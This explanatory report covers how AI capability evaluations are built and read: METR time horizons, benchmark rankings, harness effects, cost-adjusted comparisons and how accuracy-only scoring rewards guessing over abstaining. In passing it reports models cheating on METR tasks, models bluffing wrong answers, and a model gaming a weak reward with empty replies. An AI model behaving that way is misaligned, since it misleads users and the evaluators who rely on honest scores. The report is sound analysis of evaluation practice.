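
where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve passes through 80%.

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Going by the first figure, the model can do half a day's work, but going by the second, it can be trusted with only half an hour's and still fails one time in five. Extending the fitted curve to a 99% success rate would give a horizon of about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish such a figure, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks and a single faulty task could distort the result.

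The choice of success rate can also change how fast models seem to improve. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, released about three months before Opus 4.5, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by only 8%. METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends over longer periods, so one pair of models is weak evidence that they differ.

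Part of the difference could come from the curve itself. METR (2026) points out that the curve's two parameters are too few to fit its top and bottom separately. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 10.7 times its 80% horizon, so the curve forces its 20% horizon to be 10.7 times the 50% one, or about 52 hours. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at short tasks. METR suggests using a more flexible curve.

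At the length of its 50% horizon, a model may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we treat each attempt at a mixed task as a coin flip, then across the whole range GPT-5 has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) and about a 34% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8). If every attempt at every task were an independent coin flip, those figures would be 99.6% and 0.4%. Retrying therefore helps much less than the horizon might suggest, but a user who knows which tasks are in the reliable third can depend on the model for those.

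### How much the horizon depends on the tasks

Adding tasks has already altered the measured trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January 2026, the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of the older GPT-4, although the models themselves had not changed. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It noted that the new overall trend lay within the old one's margin of error, but that margin assumes an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many.

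The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't establish that models gained ability at a constant rate, and some of the growth between about 2 and 30 minutes may have required little gain in ability. Fithian's version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard one did.

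METR has few tasks at the top of its scale. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum critique, counts only 14 in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning exercises, which developers train for anyway. The critique doesn't claim that developers are targeting METR's chart, but it concludes that progress on the chart is unlikely to carry over to other work.

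By early 2026 the margins of error had become very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that people more often had to guess how long the longest tasks take humans, and that the best models could complete nearly all the tasks in the suite. In May, METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra still took the result as a sign that her January forecast for the year was much too cautious, so an estimate too imprecise for comparing two models can still help show whether the field has moved faster than expected.

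The estimates varied even more depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of counting them gave 71 hours. If horizons double every four months, the difference between the shortest and longest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

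### What kind of work the hours describe

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. METR reports that models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't cover everything a professional does in two hours. The people METR timed were new to each project, so an employee who knew the code might need far less time. The tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to other areas, including self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs, using less detailed data. The trends there were similarly exponential, but the horizons were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

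METR's newest evaluations, from 20 November 2026, add work that is harder to grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on abilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

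Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and METR required this of all its original tasks. A chart based only on such tasks could therefore show fast progress while work that depends on judgement improves more slowly. The technology commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has happened, citing OpenAI's data on internal research tasks. The 80% horizon on those tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. The tasks differ from METR's in content and in how OpenAI judged success, and the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap. It does show that a doubling time measured on one set of tasks is a poor guide to when models will manage equally long tasks of another kind.

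## Why do the same systems rank differently from one table to another?

In early September 2026, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a widely quoted index of model ability. Later that month the two were level, although neither model had changed, because the company behind the index had replaced some tests and changed the weights of others. Rankings also depend on the formula that combines the test scores, the software around each model, and whether the table takes cost into account.

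### The choice of tasks

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured how much the choice of tasks affects model rankings. One of their cases was SuperGLUE, which ranks models by their average score on eight language tasks. They recalculated the averages of more than 55 models for different selections of tasks. Six different models came first in at least one of the 70 possible selections of four tasks, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the top three places.

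The six winners are still a fairly small share of the more than 55 models, so the choice of tasks mostly changed the order among the leaders. Many of the models were variants of the transformer, and some of the changes in order may be due to chance, since the leaders performed almost equally well.

Long Range Arena compares eleven transformer models on long inputs. The model with the best overall score came first on none of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. They also report four rankings that each leave out one of these tasks, and in two of them a different model won. On VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks, they compared the ranking of 32 models on each task with the overall ranking. The average Kendall's τ was about 0.60, meaning that a typical task put about 80% of the pairs of models in the same order as the overall ranking. On some tasks τ was negative, so most pairs were in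 the opposite order.

A benchmark's choice of tasks can favour one type of model. In GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, seven of the eight tasks ask a model to relate two or more pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Transformers have an advantage on this format because they can compare the texts word by word while reading them. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally practical tasks might have encouraged work on different designs. Nearly every new language model of the period reported a GLUE score, so the bias towards this format affected most of the field.

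### Three averages, three winners

Even when the tasks are fixed, someone has to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose we test three systems on three tasks, each scored out of 100.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Median | Mean rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 48 | 99 | **59.0** | 48 | 2.33 |
| B | 38 | 60 | 70 | 56.0 | **60** | 2.00 |
| C | 40 | 62 | 50 | 50.7 | 50 | **1.67** |

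System A has the highest mean because of one outstanding result, and B has the highest median because it has no bad result outside the hardest task. C has the best mean rank because it wins two out of three tasks, though each by only two points.

The mean also depends on the scale used to mark each task. If task 3 were marked out of 50, its scores would be 49.5, 35 and 25, and B would have the highest mean. Changing the scale doesn't affect the ranking by geometric mean, because halving every score on a task lowers all the systems' results by the same factor. B has the highest geometric mean on either scale.

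This problem is severe in reinforcement learning, where researchers often test methods on dozens of old Atari games and express scores as multiples of human performance. In a few games, such as Atlantis, programs score orders of magnitude higher than people, so those games dominate the mean. Many researchers therefore report the median, but a method could fail completely on almost half the games without lowering its median. When Dehghani and colleagues compared seven methods on 46 Atari games, the mean and the median ranked them differently.

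Scores also vary from one seed to another, and researchers often can't run many repeats. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) re-examined published comparisons, accounting for this uncertainty, and found that some conclusions no longer held. They recommend reporting a confidence interval with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. The interquartile mean is less sensitive than the mean to outlier scores like those on Atlantis, and it uses more of the data than the median.

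### Tasks as voters

Combining ranks is like holding an election in which each task is a voter and each system is a candidate, and it can produce some of the same paradoxes. One appears if two weak systems join the table above. D scores 20, 30 and 60, and E scores 10, 20 and 65. Both are worse than B on every task, but both beat C on task 3, which pushes C down to fifth place there. C's mean rank worsens to 2.33 while B's stays at 2.00, so B now leads, although neither B's nor C's scores have changed.

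Arrow's theorem, a 1951 result in voting theory, shows that a cleverer rule can't fix this. With three or more candidates, every method of combining rankings has at least one of three defects: it can rank X below Y even when every voter prefers X, it can let other candidates affect the order of X and Y, or it always follows a single voter. In a benchmark, the third defect would mean that one task determines the whole ranking.

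The theorem does not apply to the mean, because the mean uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Adding D and E would not change the other systems' means. But using the mean requires assuming that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another.

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) applied this comparison to existing benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They found that the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the systems, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. If all tasks rank the systems the same way, every sensible rule for combining the results gives that same order, but then one task would have been enough. A benchmark that covers many different abilities provides more information about the systems, but its overall ranking depends more on the rule.

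### A weighted index and its revisions

The index in the example of Astra and Fable 5.1 comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of language models. Version 5, released in October 2026, combines nine tests and gives office work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. Most of the tests are scored as percentages. One of the most heavily weighted, which covers multi-week office projects and counts for 15% of the index, instead uses an Elo rating, a number calculated mainly from head-to-head comparisons of the models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index.

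Two revisions in September greatly changed the scores of existing models. The earlier figures below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and, for Opus 5, from Artificial Analysis in August. The later figures come from Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 4.3.

| Model | Before the September revisions | Version 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
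| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

Astra scored no better than Sol, the OpenAI model it replaced, before the revisions and six points higher after them. According to The Next Web, Astra had improved on long office projects but got worse at banking support, scientific programming, reasoning over long documents and a set of economically important tasks. The revisions added the test of office projects and removed the one on banking support. By version 5, Artificial Analysis had also removed the tests of the other three skills. It said it wanted harder tasks, more realistic work and more tests with private answers, and none of these aims concerns a particular model. But the old result is probably more useful to someone who needs help with scientific programming.

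Version 5 also widened the lead of the best model over the best open-weights model, one whose parameters anyone can download, from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, as open-weights, although its parameters were not yet available. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report by a Chinese technology news site, puts the best models already available for download at 32, which is 26 points behind the leader. It attributes the wider gap to private questions, which developers can't train on. That is plausible, but version 5 also changed the kinds of task, so the gap could also come from abilities that the old tests didn't cover.

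No model led all nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total, at 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, with 67%. The 12-point difference in their totals could mislead a user who mainly needs command-line work. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes setting weights by asking the people affected to choose between hypothetical results. The proposal is theoretical, and different groups would presumably want different weights.

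Totals from different versions of the index can't be compared to measure progress. Opus 5 led with 63 in August, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* later reported a new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. By then, revisions to the index had lowered Opus 5's score to 51, so the gap between the two models was 14 points rather than 2. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

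### A fitted index

The Progress Index draws on the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Instead of fixing weights in advance, a fitted index treats ability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from whatever tests each model has taken. Such methods typically assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores.

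Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 2, both with a = 1. A model that scores 73% on the easy benchmark has a capability of 1, and a model that scores 50% on the hard one has a capability of 2. The second model ranks higher despite its lower score, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. This comparison works only if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks to show how much harder the hard one is.

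Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks from 2023 onwards and 264 models. This coverage makes Epoch AI's index better suited than a weighted average to showing change over several years, when old benchmarks become too easy and new models are no longer tested on them. But one number per model can't show what the model is good at, since a model that excels at mathematics may get the same value as one that excels at programming.

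The index still depends on its mix of tests. Six of the 13 that Epoch AI runs itself are mathematics tests, and four of those are parts or editions of a single benchmark, FrontierMath. Unless the fitting corrects for this, strength in mathematics is likely to raise a model's index value more than equal strength in a field with fewer tests. The index also includes scores from outside leaderboards, which may have tested models under different conditions.

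### One model, several scores

Differences in test conditions can be as large as the differences between models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The programs differ in the wording of their instructions and in how much randomness they allow in the model's answers. When Epoch AI varied both for one model, gpt-oss, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

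Epoch AI found that the differences within this range were not statistically significant with so few questions, and that scores varied about as much when it repeated the test with identical settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the same range without that caveat. The experiment therefore shows that a lead of a few points on GPQA Diamond means little, but not that the settings mattered.

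The harness had a much larger effect on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark. Switching harnesses changed the score by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. A model may score badly only because it handles one harness's tools poorly. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and the best commercial products to find out what current systems can do. The second approach doesn't compare models like for like, because each product suits its own model.

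Outside testers also have to choose a company to run the model. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's description of Epoch AI's chart. Some providers cut answers short or refused requests when they were busy. For this experiment, Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if errors continued after three retries, a rule it doesn't apply in its regular results. The low scores therefore partly reflect the provider's reliability, which matters to customers but is a poor basis for ranking models.

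Developers also change their own test conditions from one model to the next. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic's setup for SWE-bench Verified changed. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks with three tools, including a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks but removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6. The differences between these scores therefore reflect changes in the test as well as improvements in the models.

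Leaving out tasks can by itself change a model's score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the tasks for two of its models because of technical problems. If a model solves 334 of 477, its published score is 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent effect of a harness appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed in tests with about 500 members of the public.

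*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to keep hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

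| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored higher and cost less with no reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort under the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, the run with the best score also cost the least, presumably because a model that has learned how a game works finishes it in fewer moves.

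OpenAI had objected to the official harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its products do.

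ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future system with general human-level ability should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its provider built for it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but any developer can use the same settings, so customers can get that performance. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

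A comparison that mixes the two harnesses can mislead. The figures that spread after Astra's launch were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web, which had itself repeated the comparison, points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Astra's lead over other companies' models is less certain. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ordinary testing, less than half of Astra's 62.7%, but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. That doesn't guarantee a perfect score, because the score also depends on the number of actions, but it suggests that much of Astra's lead could disappear with a different harness.

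### Taking cost into account

Most tables rank models without accounting for what they cost to run. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's average cost per task, and dividing the index score by that cost reverses the order of five models from version 4.3 of the index.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Points per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $7.63 | 7 |
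| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 | 30 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 | 168 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | $0.18 | 211 |

Points per dollar is a poor guide to what to buy, though, because it favours a nearly useless model that costs almost nothing. A buyer also needs to know what a finished task is worth. If a model succeeds with probability p and costs c per attempt, and a success is worth v, the expected gain from one attempt is pv − c.

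Treating the index as a success rate, though it is not one, shows how the best choice changes with v, the value of a completed task. Astra's expected gain is 0.53v − 3.26 dollars and GLM-5.3-Flash's is 0.42v − 0.25, so Astra is the better choice when a task is worth more than about $27. GLM-5.3-Flash is best between $1.75 and $27, and Luna between about $0.47 and $1.75. Below that, none of the five is worth using. If a failure also does harm, the comparison between models depends on v plus the cost of that harm, so the stronger model becomes worth paying for at a lower v.

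Fable 5.1 is never the best choice in this calculation, because Astra has the same score of 53 points for less than half the price. But Fable 5.1 did better on office projects and scientific programming, while Astra did better on command-line work and business software. A laboratory that needs scientific programs might reasonably pay more for Fable 5.1.

The same model can also have very different scores and prices depending on how much reasoning it does. IT之家 reports that on version 5 of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, while its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Its top score was 58, so its lowest setting scored about 35, below the 36 points of Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from the same developer.

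## What does scoring by accuracy alone encourage a model to do?

Accuracy gives a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same score, zero. The results below, from two small OpenAI models on a set of 4,326 short factual questions called SimpleQA, show how much this can hide.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

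o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, although it answered more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, o4-mini stays ahead only while L is below about 0.08, so a user would prefer it only if they thought one right answer made up for more than twelve wrong ones.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison and argues that scoring by accuracy alone helps to explain why language models still hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, likens the models to students who bluff in an exam. The team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

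### Why learning from text produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to false statements even if everything in the training text is true. They do so by comparing writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from false ones, on a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can take this test by accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. With |V| as the number of valid ones, the result is

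rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text they make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

The proof covers both ways to misclassify a statement. Accepting a false statement adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, and the model writes that statement with a probability of at least 1/|E|, which is twice as much. Rejecting valid statements that make up a share q of the real text adds q/2. If δ is zero, the model gives a total probability of q to everything it rejects. At most |V|/|E| of that goes to rejected valid statements, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to false statements.

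For example, a model that has never seen a certain woman's birthday can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects the true date and misclassifies half of the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, for its statements about her birthday. Counting the wrong dates gives the same figure.

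The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know" whenever it didn't know a fact. But that phrase would then appear more often in its output than in the training text, which would make the model worse at predicting text. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen once in a sample estimates how often the next thing will be new. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The full formula gives a lower minimum for smaller samples, about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

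Models rarely get capital cities wrong, as the theory predicts, because training text mentions them often. Invented references fit the theory less well, since most publications are also mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database does.

All of this describes a model straight after pretraining. Later training can teach it to abstain, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* denies that hallucinations are inevitable. The paper then tries to explain why later training hasn't removed them.

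### Why "I don't know" never wins

Scoring by accuracy alone encourages a model to guess rather than abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, the expected score for guessing is p, the model's probability that its best guess is right. When a question has a right answer and a finite number of possible answers, p is always above zero, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that picks birthdays at random for 1,000 strangers will get about 3 right, so its accuracy will be higher than that of a model that says it doesn't know any of them.

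A penalty of L points for a wrong answer changes the expected score of a guess to p − L(1 − p). This is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L)

An answer that a model holds with 60% confidence is worth giving at a penalty of 1 but not at a penalty of 3.

| Penalty L | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
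| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving credit of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. At L = 3, abstaining earns 0.75 points, so a model with 60% confidence should abstain rather than answer for an expected 0.6. Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to work on error and rejection from 1970.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up capacity limit for a lift could do a lot.

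### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at the ten evaluations behind four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so a made-up answer may score higher than an honest "I don't know".

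Ten evaluations are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their prominence. Five come from HELM's featured table, which developers and buyers see first. HELM has hundreds of other evaluations, and some accept "I don't know" as the right answer. One of these, a test of social bias, asks who planted a bomb and gives no evidence except the religions of two people seen running away.

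Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't solve the problem. A model that gives the user a false answer to every question, and reports 0% confidence each time, has a perfect calibration error of zero.

Specialist tests of hallucination exist, but the 2025 AI Index report, which Kalai and colleagues cite, found that they "have struggled to gain traction". SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but companies often quote only its accuracy, contrary to its creators' intentions. Kalai and colleagues therefore don't expect another specialist test to help much. They want the main benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in each question, which they call an open rubric.

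### Hiding the penalty and stating it

One experiment tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four leading models, to see what an open rubric would favour. Each model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the average score per SimpleQA question without and with this check.

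| Model | No penalty, unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

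The first column shows ordinary accuracy, the only score that the check makes worse. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which the check cut from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen it fall by 10 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 7 points for GPT-5, and might well have dropped the check.

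The second column shows that even a hidden penalty favours the check. So the change in incentive comes mostly from the penalty itself, though stating it lets the model adapt. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 under a hidden penalty of 1 and 0.22 when the question mentioned the scoring.

The third column has no penalty, so abstaining makes no sense there. The models instead used a different prompt and picked the better of their two answers. The small gains in this column show that a second attempt can improve accuracy slightly, but they don't show whether the original check does.

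Stating the rule also makes accuracy a fairer measure of knowledge. Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 on ordinary accuracy, but only 4 points behind when both were told to always guess. Kalai and colleagues ran the models on default settings and didn't intend a controlled comparison, but the two small OpenAI models showed the same effect. GPT-5-mini scored below o4-mini on ordinary accuracy, but when both were told to guess, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. Ordinary accuracy had therefore understated GPT-5-mini's knowledge relative to o4-mini's. Only about one in ten of the extra answers GPT-5-mini gave was right, so abstaining had been reasonable.

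When the penalty was high (L = 3 and L = 9), all four models without the check scored below zero, even though they were told the penalty. Each would have scored higher by declining every question. They answered too often for that penalty, which suggests that they overestimate how likely they are to be right.

### Training a model to abstain

These experiments left the models unchanged. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used reinforcement learning to train two small versions of the open model Qwen3 with a reward that doesn't penalise expressing doubt. A larger model checks each reply against stored web pages for contradictions. The reward is 1 if the larger model finds none and 0 if it finds any, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a correct answer.

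With this reward alone, the model would do best by declining everything. A second term in the training objective prevents that by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which includes many correct answers. When Chen and colleagues made this term too weak, the model earned the reward with short, uninformative replies.

Chen and colleagues tested the resulting models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on GPQA, and told them to say "I don't know" when unsure. The shares for the larger, 8-billion-parameter model can be calculated from the error and abstention rates they report.

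| Test | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

The training reduced wrong answers by about 44 percentage points on PopQA and 22 on GPQA, but it also lowered accuracy by about 2 and 5 points. Judged by accuracy alone, the trained model looks slightly worse on both benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues made both models answer every question, the trained model did as well as the original, scoring 20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA and 48.8% against 48.2% on GPQA, which suggests that the drop in accuracy didn't come from lost knowledge.

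The effect also appeared in longer replies. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained the model to score well with a grader that rated overall quality. In their tests of long replies, this raised the share of false claims from 62% to 65%, apparently because the grader scored elaborate answers higher than accurate ones.

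This is good evidence that a reward can change how often a model bluffs. It is weaker evidence that the credit for abstaining caused the change, because the new reward also differed from the others in how it checked facts. None of the comparison runs used the same checker with credit for correct answers only, which would have isolated the effect of crediting abstention.

### How models do when errors cost points

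The most visible test that penalises wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, with the total running from −100 to 100. When the test came out, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best scored barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The most accurate model, Grok 4, did not have the highest total.

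Scores have risen a long way since then. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rise can't come from an easier test. Training on the published questions doesn't seem to explain it either, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

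Ranking by accuracy still gives a different winner. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its total of 46 means it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. The better choice for a given user depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. At a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

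Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. This rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it had declined, its rate rises to 25/40, or 62.5%, though it makes no more errors than before. A model can also have a low rate without knowing most of the answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but it must have got at most about 48% of the questions right, since it wasn't among the top three on the total.

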